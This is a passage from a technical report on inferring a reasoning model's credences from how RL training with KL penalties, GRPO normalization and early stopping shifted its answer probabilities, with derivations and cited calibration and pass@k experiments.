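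Davis and Recht also give an exact result for any group size G. Applying it to groups with a shared label, the reward's rate is (2p − 1) × c(π), where

$$c(\pi) = \sum_{s=0}^{G-1}\binom{G-1}{s}\pi^s(1-\pi)^{G-1-s}\left[\sqrt{\frac{G-s-1}{s+1}}+\sqrt{\frac{s}{G-s}}\right].$$

Here s is the number of other responses in the group that give A. In large groups c approaches 1/√(π(1 − π)), but it can't grow without limit in a finite group. As π approaches 1, it approaches √(G − 1), which is 3.87 for groups of 16. The inversion with K3 in the loss becomes

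$$2p-1 = \frac{\beta}{c(\pi)}\cdot\frac{\pi-\pi_0}{\pi(1-\pi)}.$$

For p = 0.9, π₀ = 0.5, β = 0.04 and groups of 16, the tuned probability of A is then 0.9934 instead of 0.9994. Applied to 0.9934, the large-group formula would give p = 0.62 and the simple inversion would give 0.60, although the true value is 0.9. The choice between these formulas therefore matters as much as the choice of penalty.

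Groups of two are simpler. The response with the higher reward has an advantage of +1 and the other has −1, so c = 1 and the standard deviation has no further effect. Vojnovic and Yun's formula for this case depends on how much more often A beats B than B beats A. With a shared label, that difference is 2p − 1, and inverting the formula gives the unnormalized K3 formula.

A finite group also changes the result for the true KL gradient, though only in theory. With groups of 16 and p = 0.9, a solution exists, but it gives B a probability of about 2 × 10⁻³⁴. B would stop appearing in training long before its probability fell that low, so its final probability would depend mostly on when the run ended.

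Algorithms that subtract the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation need a smaller correction. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that including a response's own reward in that average multiplies its expected advantage by (G − 1)/G, where G is the group size. A penalty in the loss does not shrink with it, so the inversion has to use β × G/(G − 1). In groups of four, ignoring this would make a chance of 0.9 come out as 0.8. RLOO leaves each response's own reward out of the average and needs no correction.

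### Other ways to scale the reward

Some code subtracts K1 from the reward before dividing the total by the group's standard deviation. This combines the only correct estimate in Shah and colleagues' comparison with GRPO's normalization, and it can make the trained policy the same for every p above 0.5. Suppose that A and B are single tokens. In a large group where A is right, A's total reward exceeds B's by 1 − β(logit π − logit π₀). The standard deviation is proportional to the size of this difference, so the division keeps only its sign. The penalty therefore has no effect on the update until the log-odds have risen by 1/β, and then it stops any further rise. Since the log-odds rise by 1/β for every p above 0.5, the simple inversion would give a chance of 1 each time. With long traces, the log-ratios vary between responses with the same answer, so the outcome is less clear.

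Other algorithms divide by the group's average reward. In large groups this makes training maximize the average of ln t, which Davis and Recht also find for a method that trains only on correct samples. For two answers and shared labels, the reward's rate is

$$\frac{p}{\pi}-\frac{1-p}{1-\pi} = \frac{p-\pi}{\pi(1-\pi)}.$$

Without a penalty, training would settle at π = p, so the tuned probability would equal the chance of being correct. With the true KL penalty, p = π + βπ(1 − π)(logit π − logit π₀), where the last term is a small correction if β is small. The choice of divisor alone can thus determine whether a policy ends up calibrated or always picks A.

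A reader cannot tell from a model's accuracy which formula applies. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports training a one-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. After 80 steps, standard GRPO reached an accuracy of 0.526, and two runs without division by the standard deviation or by response length reached 0.529 and 0.544. The difference between the methods was no bigger than the variation between runs.

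### Evidence that normalization distorts confidence

Bereket and Leskovec tested how the standard deviation affects calibration. Their models stated a probability between 0.01 and 0.99 that an event would happen. The reward was the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability the model had given to the actual outcome. This reward is highest on average when the model states the true probability, as with the pretraining loss but not with a reward for correctness alone. A correct algorithm should therefore produce calibrated statements without any inversion.

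The first experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. The model was a table of adjustable numbers used to choose one of 99 probabilities for each category. In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B predicted whether reducing a given gene's activity would strongly affect a specified pattern of gene activity in cells. The correct answers came from a large laboratory experiment using the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and the model was tested on genes it had not seen in training. PPO, the fourth algorithm in the table, estimates the expected reward with a separate network instead of a group average.

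| Algorithm | ECE, artificial | ECE, CRISPR | AUROC, artificial | AUROC, CRISPR | Accuracy, artificial | Accuracy, CRISPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without standard deviation | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Removing one division nearly eliminated the miscalibration and barely changed accuracy. On the artificial questions, GRPO pushed the model to 0.99 for every category with a true probability above 0.5 and to 0.01 for every category below it. The model therefore stated the same probability for a category at 0.55 as for one at 0.95, and the lower AUROC reflects this loss of information.

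Bereket and Leskovec explain this by the different spread of rewards under the two outcomes. When a model mostly states high probabilities, its rewards vary much more if the event doesn't happen than if it does. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore shrinks the punishment for overconfidence more than the reward for being right. A short calculation made for this report shows how strong the effect is. Suppose that the stated probabilities cluster closely around some value x, with a small spread d. The rewards then have a standard deviation of about d/x if the event happens and d/(1 − x) if it doesn't. Raising x increases the reward at a rate of 1/x if the event happens and lowers it at a rate of 1/(1 − x) if it doesn't. After the division, both rates become 1/d, and the average push on x is (2p − 1)/d. The sign of this push doesn't depend on x, so the stated probabilities move all the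 way to one end of the scale. The same factor of 2p − 1 appears in the GRPO inversions, also because each group shares one outcome.

The experiments don't test those inversions, because β was only 0.001 in the CRISPR runs and Bereket and Leskovec looked at the probabilities the models stated, not how often the models chose each response. The experiments do show that the normalization matters in a real language model with groups of only four responses. The comparison slightly favors the other algorithms, because the GRPO model came from a late point in training, after its validation reward had begun to fall, whereas the other models came from their best point.

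### Clipping and old samples

GRPO and PPO often make several updates from one batch of responses. They clip these updates to keep the policy from moving too far from the one that generated the batch. Once a response's probability has changed by more than a set fraction, often 20%, in the direction its advantage favors, that response stops contributing to the reward part of the update. Clipping limits the size of each step but shouldn't move the point where training settles, because the new and old policies agree there, so nothing is clipped. Vojnovic and Yun leave clipping out of their analysis, as does Mroueh.

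Bereket and Leskovec's experiments support using the same formula with or without clipping. On the artificial questions, they made ten updates per batch with clipping limits of 0.2 and 0.001, the second strict enough to make clipping frequent. GRPO's ECE stayed at 0.239. Without the division by the standard deviation, ECE was 0.005 under both limits, compared with 0.002 for one update per batch and no clipping. Clipping can still slow a run enough that it ends before converging.

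Old samples are a bigger concern. The formulas in this section assume that samples come from the current policy, but large runs often generate responses with a copy that is several updates behind. Shah and colleagues note that none of the four combinations in their table gives the correct KL gradient in that case. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) shows that old samples can interact with GRPO's normalization to reinforce drift on difficult questions, though clipping, group size and the penalty can change the net effect.

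Some algorithms also measure the penalty from that older copy instead of from the original model. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the exponential formula for this case, with the older copy in place of π₀. The log-ratio between the final policy and the original model is then a sum over many such steps, so it can't be used with the stated β. If the code instead replaces the reference model only occasionally, and each stage reaches its optimum, k stages have the same effect as a single stage with a penalty of β/k, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows.

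### From settings to formula

The table covers the case of two possible answers, one of them right. A response earns a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't, and all responses in a group share the same label. L stands for logit π − logit π₀, and D for (π − π₀)/(π(1 − π)). "Averaged" means the code subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, with that response included in the average, and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

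| Reward scaling | Penalty | Solve for p | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, PPO or averaged | K1 in the reward | 2p − 1 = βL | Standard formula |
| RLOO or PPO | K2 in the loss | 2p − 1 = βL | Tang and Munos |
| RLOO or PPO | K3 in the loss | 2p − 1 = βD | Tang and Munos |
| Averaged | K2 or K3 in the loss | As in the two rows above, with β × G/(G − 1) | Derived here |
| GRPO, groups of two | K3 in the loss | 2p − 1 = βD | Vojnovic and Yun |
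| GRPO, any group size | K3 in the loss | 2p − 1 = βD/c(π) | Derived here |
| GRPO, very large groups | K3 in the loss | 2p − 1 = βD√(π(1 − π)) | Derived here |
| GRPO, very large groups | K2 in the loss | 2p − 1 = βL√(π(1 − π)), if the policy has not collapsed | Derived here |
| GRPO, very large groups | K1 subtracted before the division | p can't be recovered | Derived here |
| Division by the group's average, very large groups | K2 in the loss | p = π + βπ(1 − π)L | Derived here |
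| Any | K1 in the loss | No effective penalty, so none of these formulas applies | Shah and colleagues |
| RLOO or PPO | K3 in the reward | No reliable formula, since training tends to collapse | Shah and colleagues |

For a reasoning model, the rows with K2 or K3 in the loss apply at the final answer token, with π and π₀ measured after the same trace. In the GRPO rows, the standard deviation comes from the whole group, so c(π) and √(π(1 − π)) must use A's total probability over all traces, while L and D use its probability after that one trace.

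## Runs with no KL penalty, early stopping or several training stages

All of these formulas apply only if β is above zero and training continued until the policy stopped changing. Many recent runs set β to zero, and some of the others probably stopped too early.

### What developers report

*DAPO* (2025), an open recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, dropped the KL penalty as unnecessary, on the grounds that a model learning to write long reasoning traces moves far from its starting point anyway. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for very long responses, followed it. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PrAg-PO*, call dropping the penalty common practice and note that two other successors of GRPO, Dr. GRPO and GSPO, also did so. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, omit it because earlier work had found better performance and broader exploration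 without it. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped it for lack of memory, since two H100 GPUs couldn't hold both the reference model and the model being trained.

Most of the newest large recipes also omit the KL penalty. Lambert reports in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* (the tenth lecture of the course mentioned earlier) that GLM-5 removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and that the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference policy. For TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert's team found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they settled on β = 0. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) varies the penalty's strength by domain and reports that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics.

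Published values of β above zero vary widely. *Euston* (2026), which trains a model to judge mathematical statements, uses 0.001 and calls it low. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses 0.001 for school mathematics, Lambert gives 0.05 as the current setting in the Open Instruct library, and *ReviewGuard* (2026), on assistance with peer review, uses 0.1. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, says that most papers include a KL term. That may well be true of the literature as a whole, but it does not describe the large reasoning models above well.

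### Training time as a substitute for β

A run without a penalty still starts at the reference model and moves away from it gradually, so the length of training might do the work of β. In one idealized case it does so exactly. Suppose that each training step multiplies the probability of every answer by e^(ηp(a)), where η is a step size, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After T steps,

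$$\pi_T(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\,e^{\eta T p(a)}.$$

This is the exponential formula with β = 1/(ηT). With η = 0.01, stopping after 1,000 steps has the same effect as training to convergence with β = 0.1, and stopping after 10,000 steps has the same effect as using β = 0.01.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) obtains this path by solving a penalized problem exactly at every step, with the latest policy as the reference. Kimi K1.5 and K2 come close to this. They use a squared loss that fits the log-ratio between the new policy and the latest one to η times the difference between the reward and its average. Lambert is right that K2 has no explicit KL penalty, but its policy could still end up near the exponential formula, with a β that depends on how long it trained. The match is not exact, because the loss also favors policies near the latest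 one, but Huang and colleagues prove that small steps keep the resulting bias small.

The small experiments in *Target Policy Optimization* include another variant, with a KL penalty of 0.04 measured from the policy that generated the current batch. If every update reached its optimum, 100 batches would act like a single penalty of 0.0004.

### Plain gradient ascent

Most recipes use policy gradients, which behave differently. Take two answers, exactly one of them right, and give the model one adjustable score (a *logit*) for each. A's log-odds L are the difference between the two scores. Raising A's score increases the share of correct answers at the rate π(1 − π)(2p − 1), and raising B's score decreases it at the same rate. Gradient ascent moves both scores, so

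$$\frac{dL}{dt} = 2\eta\,\pi(1-\pi)(2p-1) = \frac{\eta\,(2p-1)}{1+\cosh L},$$

where t counts steps and cosh L = (e^L + e^(−L))/2. Multiplying both sides by 1 + cosh L and integrating gives

$$L + \sinh L = L_0 + \sinh L_0 + (2p-1)\,\eta t.$$

Here L₀ is the reference model's log-odds and sinh L = (e^L − e^(−L))/2. When L is large, sinh L is about e^L/2 and much larger than the other terms on the left, so L is roughly ln(2(2p − 1)ηt). The log-odds therefore grow as the logarithm of time, so doubling the length of the run adds only about 0.7 to them.

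If training starts from 50/50 and runs until ηt = 1,000, an answer with p = 0.9 reaches log-odds of 7.37 and one with p = 0.6 reaches 5.96. The difference is about 1.4, or roughly ln 4, whereas the exponential formula would make the first log-odds four times the second. If β is chosen so that the simple inversion returns 0.9 for the first answer, it returns 0.82 for the second instead of 0.6.

The correct inversion here solves the integrated equation for p. For large L, 2p − 1 is then proportional to the tuned odds rather than their logarithm, so errors in the odds matter more. If the estimate of B's probability is 10% too high, a p of 0.9 is recovered as about 0.86. The reference model has little effect on the result unless an answer starts out rare. Starting A at 90% instead of 50% adds 6.6 to the right-hand side, while training adds 200 even for p = 0.6. But if the reference model gives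 A 0.1%, the starting constant is −506, and after the same training with p = 0.6 the policy still gives A only 0.17%.

For gradient ascent on logits, a theorem in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) gives the growth rate of the log-ratio between two outcomes as one outcome's probability times its advantage, minus the same product for the other. With two answers this rate is 2π(1 − π)(2p − 1), as above, and it is 250 times smaller at π = 0.999 than at π = 0.5. Sinha, Elango and Liu nevertheless say that the log-ratio evolves linearly in the reward difference, so that the ratio diverges exponentially, as it does with the fixed factor per step. Their argument supposes that the leading outcome's advantage can stay constant while its probability rises, but the advantage shrinks because the average reward rises towards that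 outcome's own reward. The policy still ends up concentrated on one answer, but much more slowly than they say.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation speeds this up. In large groups the equation becomes

$$2\sinh(L/2) = 2\sinh(L_0/2) + (2p-1)\,\eta t,$$

so L grows as twice the logarithm of time, and the chances of 0.9 and 0.6 end about 2.8 apart. In groups of ordinary size, growth slows again once most groups contain only one answer.

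Real networks differ from both idealized cases. The same weights are used for every question, so training on one question changes the log-odds of others. *DAPO* also uses AdamW, an optimizer that divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size. When gradients shrink across all weights, AdamW's steps shrink less than the gradients do, so the log-odds may grow faster than the logarithm of time.

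### Early stopping can reverse the order

With three or more answers, gradient ascent can get the ranking wrong for a while. Suppose the reference probabilities of A, B and C are (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) and their chances of being correct are (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). The average reward is 0.35. Each score moves at a rate equal to the answer's probability times its advantage, which is 0.015 for A, 0.035 for B and −0.050 for C. B's log-ratio rises faster than A's, and A's probability falls slightly at first. Inverting an early checkpoint would therefore rank B above A, although A is more likely to be right.

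Huang and colleagues construct a question on which the base model gives the best response at least one time in six. They prove that gradient ascent first makes that response exponentially rare, while the expected reward keeps rising, and that the number of steps then needed to come within ε of the best reward grows exponentially in 1/√ε. This holds with exact gradients and with any strength of KL penalty towards the base model. The question is a worst case built for the proof, but it shows that a rising reward curve can't be taken as evidence that the probabilities are moving steadily towards the formula.

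### When the stated β never takes effect

A penalty slows the movement of L by β times the distance already covered:

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = \frac{\eta\,\bigl[(2p-1) - \beta(L-L_0)\bigr]}{1+\cosh L}.$$

The bracket reaches zero at the value given by the simple formula, L − L₀ = (2p − 1)/β. But the denominator grows exponentially as L moves toward that value, so the time needed grows roughly as e^((2p−1)/β). From a 50/50 start with p = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the log-odds come within 10% of their final value when ηt reaches about 4,700. With β = 0.05, ηt must reach about 7.7 million.

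The next table shows where runs with different penalties are at ηt = 1,000 and what the simple inversion returns if one relies on the stated β.

| β | True chance | Log-odds reached | Log-odds at the optimum | Recovered chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 6.2 | 8 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 2 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 7.3 | 80 | 0.54 |
| 0.01 | 0.6 | 5.7 | 20 | 0.53 |
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 7.4 | 800 | 0.50 |
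| 0.001 | 0.6 | 5.9 | 200 | 0.50 |

At β = 0.1, the run has converged on the uncertain question but not on the confident one, so the inversion recovers the right credence for the first but understates the model's confidence on the second. At β = 0.001, the developers stopped the run before the penalty had much effect, so the log-odds are nearly what they would have been without it.

In *Euston*, the model answers True or False and earns 1 or 0, which is very close to the two-answer case, with β = 0.001. For a statement with p = 0.9, the simple formula gives the wrong label a probability of about 10⁻³⁴⁷, which no run will reach. A run is more likely to reach the optimum if the code puts K3 in the loss. As shown earlier, that penalty leaves weak answers far more probable, and the time needed to reach its optimum grows only as 1/β.

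Evidence is mixed on whether real runs reach the optimum of the KL-penalized objective. In one comparison at β = 0.1, Shah and colleagues trained for only 150 steps with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which may have been too few to reach it. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that in long runs the KL term eventually dominates the loss and the policy updates shrink. This would happen if the policy were nearing the optimum, but shrinking updates don't show that every answer's probability has settled.

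### Resetting the reference model

*Scaling Up RL* addresses the stall by periodically replacing the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and restarting the optimizer. If each of k stages reaches its optimum, together they act like one stage with a penalty of β/k. For the question where the original reference model gives A 60%, p(A) is 0.55 and β is 0.1, three stages raise A to 80.3%, then 91.7%, then 96.8%. An outsider who compares the final policy with the original model using β = 0.1 estimates p(A) as 0.65. They would get the correct 0.55 by using β/3, or by keeping β = 0.1 and comparing the final policy with the last reference model.

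The last reference model is the better choice, because p can change between stages as the network learns to distinguish more questions. If A's chance was 0.55 in the first stage, 0.7 in the second and 0.9 in the third, comparing with the original model gives the average of the three, 0.72. Comparing with the last reference gives 0.9, which matches what the model has learned by the end.

Resets also make convergence more plausible. Each stage can use a strong penalty and move the policy only a short distance, which avoids the exponentially long wait, and these distances add up. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any sequence of policies in which every stage ends close enough to its own optimum, the final policy comes close to the best reward and, on most questions, keeps the best responses at least half as likely as they were under the base model. They also show that training with simplified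 versions of PPO and GRPO can meet this condition. An inversion also needs accurate probabilities for the weak answers, which the guarantee doesn't cover and which contribute little to the reward or to the probability of the best responses.

### When β changes during the run

Some runs adjust β to hold the divergence near a target. Lambert gives the rule from the first work to apply RLHF to language models:

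$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t),$$

where eₜ is the relative amount by which the divergence exceeds its target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2. Each update can therefore change β by at most 2%. A hundred updates at the upper limit would turn a β of 0.1 into 0.72. Lambert says that practice has since moved back to small fixed values or none, but *PowerGenie* (2026), which designs power converters, still uses a similar rule.

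With a fixed reference model, the optimum depends only on the current β. Once β has stopped changing and the policy has reached that optimum, the earlier values no longer matter, and an inversion needs the final β from the training log. If the policy has not reached the optimum, the earlier values matter too, and no single β describes the run. When the reference model is reset between stages, every stage contributes to the log-ratio.

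### Stages with different rewards

Developers often train for several things in turn. Let stage j have reward rⱼ and penalty βⱼ, and let each stage take the previous stage's final policy as its reference. If every stage reaches its optimum, the log-ratios add:

$$\ln\frac{\pi_k(a)}{\pi_0(a)} = \sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{r_j(a)}{\beta_j} + \text{constant}.$$

Suppose the first stage rewards a judge's approval, which is 0.5 for A and 0.7 for B, and the second rewards correctness, with A having a 0.55 chance of being correct and B 0.45. Both stages have β = 0.1. A's log-odds fall by 2 in the first stage and rise by 1 in the second, so A goes from 60% to 36%. Inverting the whole change as if correctness had caused all of it gives A a chance of 0.45, while inverting the second stage alone gives 0.55. In the ideal case, the final policy is the same whichever stage comes first, and it is impossible to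 tell from that policy alone how much of the total change came from correctness.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a pipeline that can't be treated as a simple sum over training stages. DeepSeek first trained specialist models with reinforcement learning in six domains and used their outputs as training data for the final model. This imitation step has no reward or β, so it adds an unknown amount to every log-ratio, and an inversion can only start from the model it produced. The final reinforcement learning stage then mixed reasoning, agent tasks and human alignment. On reasoning tasks, the reward combined correctness with a penalty for length and a bonus for keeping to one language. If these terms simply add, inverting that stage returns p(a) plus the average of the other terms for answer a. An answer that takes longer traces to reach would therefore look less likely to be right than it is. Because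 the strength of the KL penalty can differ by domain, a single published β would not be enough for the inversion.

### What an outsider would need

Recovering credences from a single stage with a working KL penalty requires the starting and final models, the configuration file and the final β. If the reference model was reset during training, the last reference model has to be used as the starting model. If the pipeline used several rewards, an outsider needs the models from immediately before and after the correctness stage, even if the developers released only the finished model. These requirements exclude even many open models, because some were trained without the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists GLM-4.5 and Olmo among those whose developers dropped it for rule-based rewards.

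For a run without a penalty, even complete settings may not be enough to determine ηt. *DAPO* comes with code and data, and its settings include the learning rate, the batch size of 512 questions and the 16 responses per question. These don't give ηt for a particular question, because how far each update moves the model's answers to it also depends on the shared weights and the optimizer. *DAPO* also discards groups whose responses are all right or all wrong and draws new ones until the batch is full, so a question to which the model almost always gives the same answer contributes to few of the updates.

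Logging the divergence doesn't solve the problem either. Lambert shows a public run of OLMo-2-7B in which the divergence from the starting model rises and then fluctuates over about a million responses, although β was 0 throughout. In both idealized cases with two answers, the divergence would only rise.

The remaining evidence comes from labelled questions and checkpoints saved during the run. The earlier method of estimating β from labelled two-answer questions can also test whether a single β fits the run. The test groups questions by how much the picked answer's log-odds rose and measures accuracy in each group. If accuracy minus one half is proportional to the rise in log-odds, the run behaved as though it had a β, and the slope gives its value. If accuracy minus one half is instead proportional to the tuned odds, plain gradient ascent is the better model. Repeating the comparison at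 an earlier checkpoint helps rule out a chance fit, since under the exponential formula the effective β should fall in inverse proportion to the number of steps.

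## Whether narrowing and entropy collapse destroy the information

In the three-answer example, training at β = 0.1 moves the policy from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.968, 0.029, 0.003). The policy's *entropy*, −Σ π(a) ln π(a), which measures how spread out these probabilities are, falls from 1.03 to 0.15. Researchers call a large fall like this *entropy collapse*. But the inversion still recovers all three answers' chances of being correct exactly, so low entropy does not prove that training has destroyed information.

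An inversion works only if the log-ratios still depend on the chances of being correct. In *sharpening*, the answers to a question that are more likely to be right have higher log-ratios, and answers equally likely to be right have equal log-ratios. The formula predicts this, so an inversion can undo the sharpening. In *collapse*, the log-ratios depend on something else, such as which answers the model happened to produce early in training, and the differences between the answers' chances are lost. Most published measurements can't distinguish sharpening from collapse.

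### Fewer problems solved in many attempts

In the best-known evidence of narrowing, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They measured *pass@k*, the share of problems on which at least one of k responses is right. The tuned models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the original version of a 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128.

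The trend is clearest in a run that Yue and colleagues carried out themselves. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems with GRPO and no KL penalty, and kept 821 similar problems for testing. All figures are percentages:

| Training steps | pass@1, training set | pass@256, training set | pass@1, test set | pass@256, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
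| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Sharpening alone can produce this pattern. Of the ten questions that the model can't tell apart, A is right on six, B on three and C on one. The reference model gives every answer at least 20%, so 256 attempts almost always include the right one, and pass@256 rounds to 100%. The best policy at β = 0.1 gives C only 0.26%, so on the question where C is right, 256 attempts include it 49% of the time. Overall, pass@1 rises from 41% to 59% while pass@256 falls to about 95%, but every credence can still be recovered from the policy's probabilities.

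Yue and colleagues also asked whether the tuned models' solutions were new. In repeated attempts at the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, the original 7B model solved 23, and the tuned model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a sample of programming problems, the tuned model solved 20, and the original model solved all but one of those. They then drew 16 responses from each model to each of two competition problems and measured how probable each response was under the original model, averaged per token. The tuned model's responses fell among those that the original model was most likely to write.

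This last result is encouraging for inversion, which divides by the reference probability, because it suggests that the tuned model's typical responses are not extremely rare under the reference model. But two problems are little evidence, and the comparison leaves out the answers that training suppressed, whose probabilities inversion also needs.

Lower entropy explained only part of the narrowing. When Yue and colleagues raised the tuned model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the original model's, pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the original's. This doesn't establish collapse, because even ideal training would change the model in ways that a single temperature change can't reproduce. In another test, they added a KL penalty with β = 0.001. Pass@1 stayed about the same, but pass@128 was much lower than without the penalty. Including a KL penalty therefore doesn't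 guarantee that a run has kept the reference model's alternatives.

### Problems solved only after training

Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR does not give models new reasoning abilities. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems for 20 epochs (passes through the data), with eight responses per problem and no KL penalty. They tracked the problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. The tuned model began to solve some of these early in training, but it stopped solving a larger number that the original model could solve, so the total number of solved problems fell and hid the gains.

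Most of the loss came between epochs 5 and 20, when average pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks hardly changed, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Chen and colleagues explain this by noting that if a model gets one response in eight right, its chance of failing 256 times in a row is (7/8)²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻¹⁵. More training on that problem can barely improve pass@256, but it still concentrates probability on the solutions the model already favors.

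To test the explanation, they updated the model only on problems where all eight responses were wrong. This raised pass@256 above the original model's on the difficult benchmarks, whereas updating only on problems with more successes tended to lower it. They also built a method that weights each problem by how much it could still add to pass@k. On a 2025 competition with 30 problems, the method raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems, while standard GRPO lowered it to 46.7%. On the other three benchmarks, the method beat the original model's pass@256 by at most 0.4 points.

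"Unsolvable" here means unsolved in 256 attempts. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average will fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time, so the original model may already have been able to solve some of the newly solved problems. The training experiment is better evidence than the tracking because it changes which problems the model learns from, and the total then moves in the predicted direction.

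Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, argue that both sides are partly right and cite work by Liu and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues that also found new solutions after RLVR. On their account, training first raises the probability of good answers that are already common, while the probability of a better but rare answer hardly changes. Once the common answers approach their maximum probability, the rare one becomes more probable whenever the model happens to produce it. The earlier example of early stopping, where B rose before the better answer A, follows the same pattern. During the first stage the log-ratios rank the answers wrongly, and longer training corrects the ranking only if the model still produces the better answer.

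The dispute is about whether a right answer appears at least once, which is weak evidence about credences. A problem can go from solved to unsolved because its right answer belongs to a class where that answer is usually wrong, as C did above, and inversion can account for that. It can also become unsolved because the model happened not to sample the right answer for a while, and inversion would wrongly count this as evidence against the answer. A newly solved problem shows that training raised a right answer from a very low probability, but not that it raised the answer by the right amount.

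### Entropy and confidence

Cui and colleagues (2025) fitted a relation between entropy and performance in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. According to *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026), they found that models often trade entropy for performance, so their performance levels off predictably. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that Cui and colleagues traced the fall in entropy mainly to tokens with a strong positive covariance between probability and advantage, meaning that tokens the model already favors also score above average.

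A short calculation shows why covariance matters. If an update adds a small amount δ(a) to the score of each answer a, the entropy changes by

$$\Delta H \approx -\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(\ln \pi(a),\, \delta(a)\bigr),$$

where the covariance weights each answer by its current probability. In the idealized training that multiplies each probability by e^(ηp(a)), δ(a) is ηp(a). In the three-answer example, the covariance between ln π₀(a) and p(a) is 0.074, so the first step lowers the entropy by about 0.074η. Entropy falls whenever the more probable answers are also more likely to be right, as they should be if the reference model is any good. Positive covariance is therefore a normal part of sharpening and can't be used to detect collapse.

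Performance can also improve without a loss of entropy. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 problems and added an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Accuracy on a 2024 competition kept improving and ended higher than in the run without the bonus. Across checkpoints, the correlation between entropy and average accuracy ranged from −0.89 on a programming benchmark to 0.63 on an instruction-following test.

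Jin and colleagues also connect entropy collapse to miscalibration. Before training, right responses usually had a higher average log-probability per token than wrong ones. After GRPO, both kinds had become more probable and the gap had narrowed. An entropy coefficient of −0.001, which rewards low entropy, made both changes stronger, and coefficients of 0.001 and 0.002 made them weaker, so the runs with the lowest entropy were also the most overconfident.

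This is good evidence that overconfidence and entropy collapse go together, but sharpening alone would also narrow the gap. Suppose a calibrated reference model gives its favored answer a probability of 90% on one question and 60% on another. The logarithms of these probabilities differ by 0.41. After ideal training at β = 0.1, the probabilities are 99.996% and 91.7%, and their logarithms differ by only 0.09 because both are close to zero. Yet the difference in log-odds has grown from 1.8 to 7.8, so the two questions are easier to tell apart by their log-odds than before. Jin and colleagues' measure also averages over every token in a response, so it partly reflects how predictable the wording is.

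In their other experiments, raising GRPO's upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28, with the same reward and data, prevented entropy collapse and increased entropy. Several updates per batch made entropy fall faster under the standard limits and rise faster under the higher one. The final probabilities therefore reflect these settings as well as the chances of being correct. Less varied training data also lowered entropy, although a model trained on only about 600 problems performed about as well as one trained on all 17,000. With so few problems, the model may have memorized many of the answers, in which case p(a) has moved towards 0 or 1 and low entropy is appropriate.

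An entropy bonus changes the inversion. If training adds α times the entropy to the net score of a model that answers at once, the derivation from before gives

$$p(a) = (\alpha + \beta)\ln \pi(a) - \beta \ln \pi_0(a) + \text{constant}.$$

When β = 0, the reference model drops out of the equation and a fixed α replaces the penalty. A bonus that switches on and off, like the one Jin and colleagues used, has no single α to put into the equation.

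### How training erases differences

Sampling is the most common way for training to lose information. In theory, two answers that are always right should keep their original proportions. But a real update sees only a few responses and reinforces whichever right answers are among them. Fan and colleagues derive the policy that would be best for a single group of G responses:

$$\hat\pi(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{Z'}\exp\!\left(\frac{N(a)\,\mathrm{Adv}(a)}{\beta G}\right).$$

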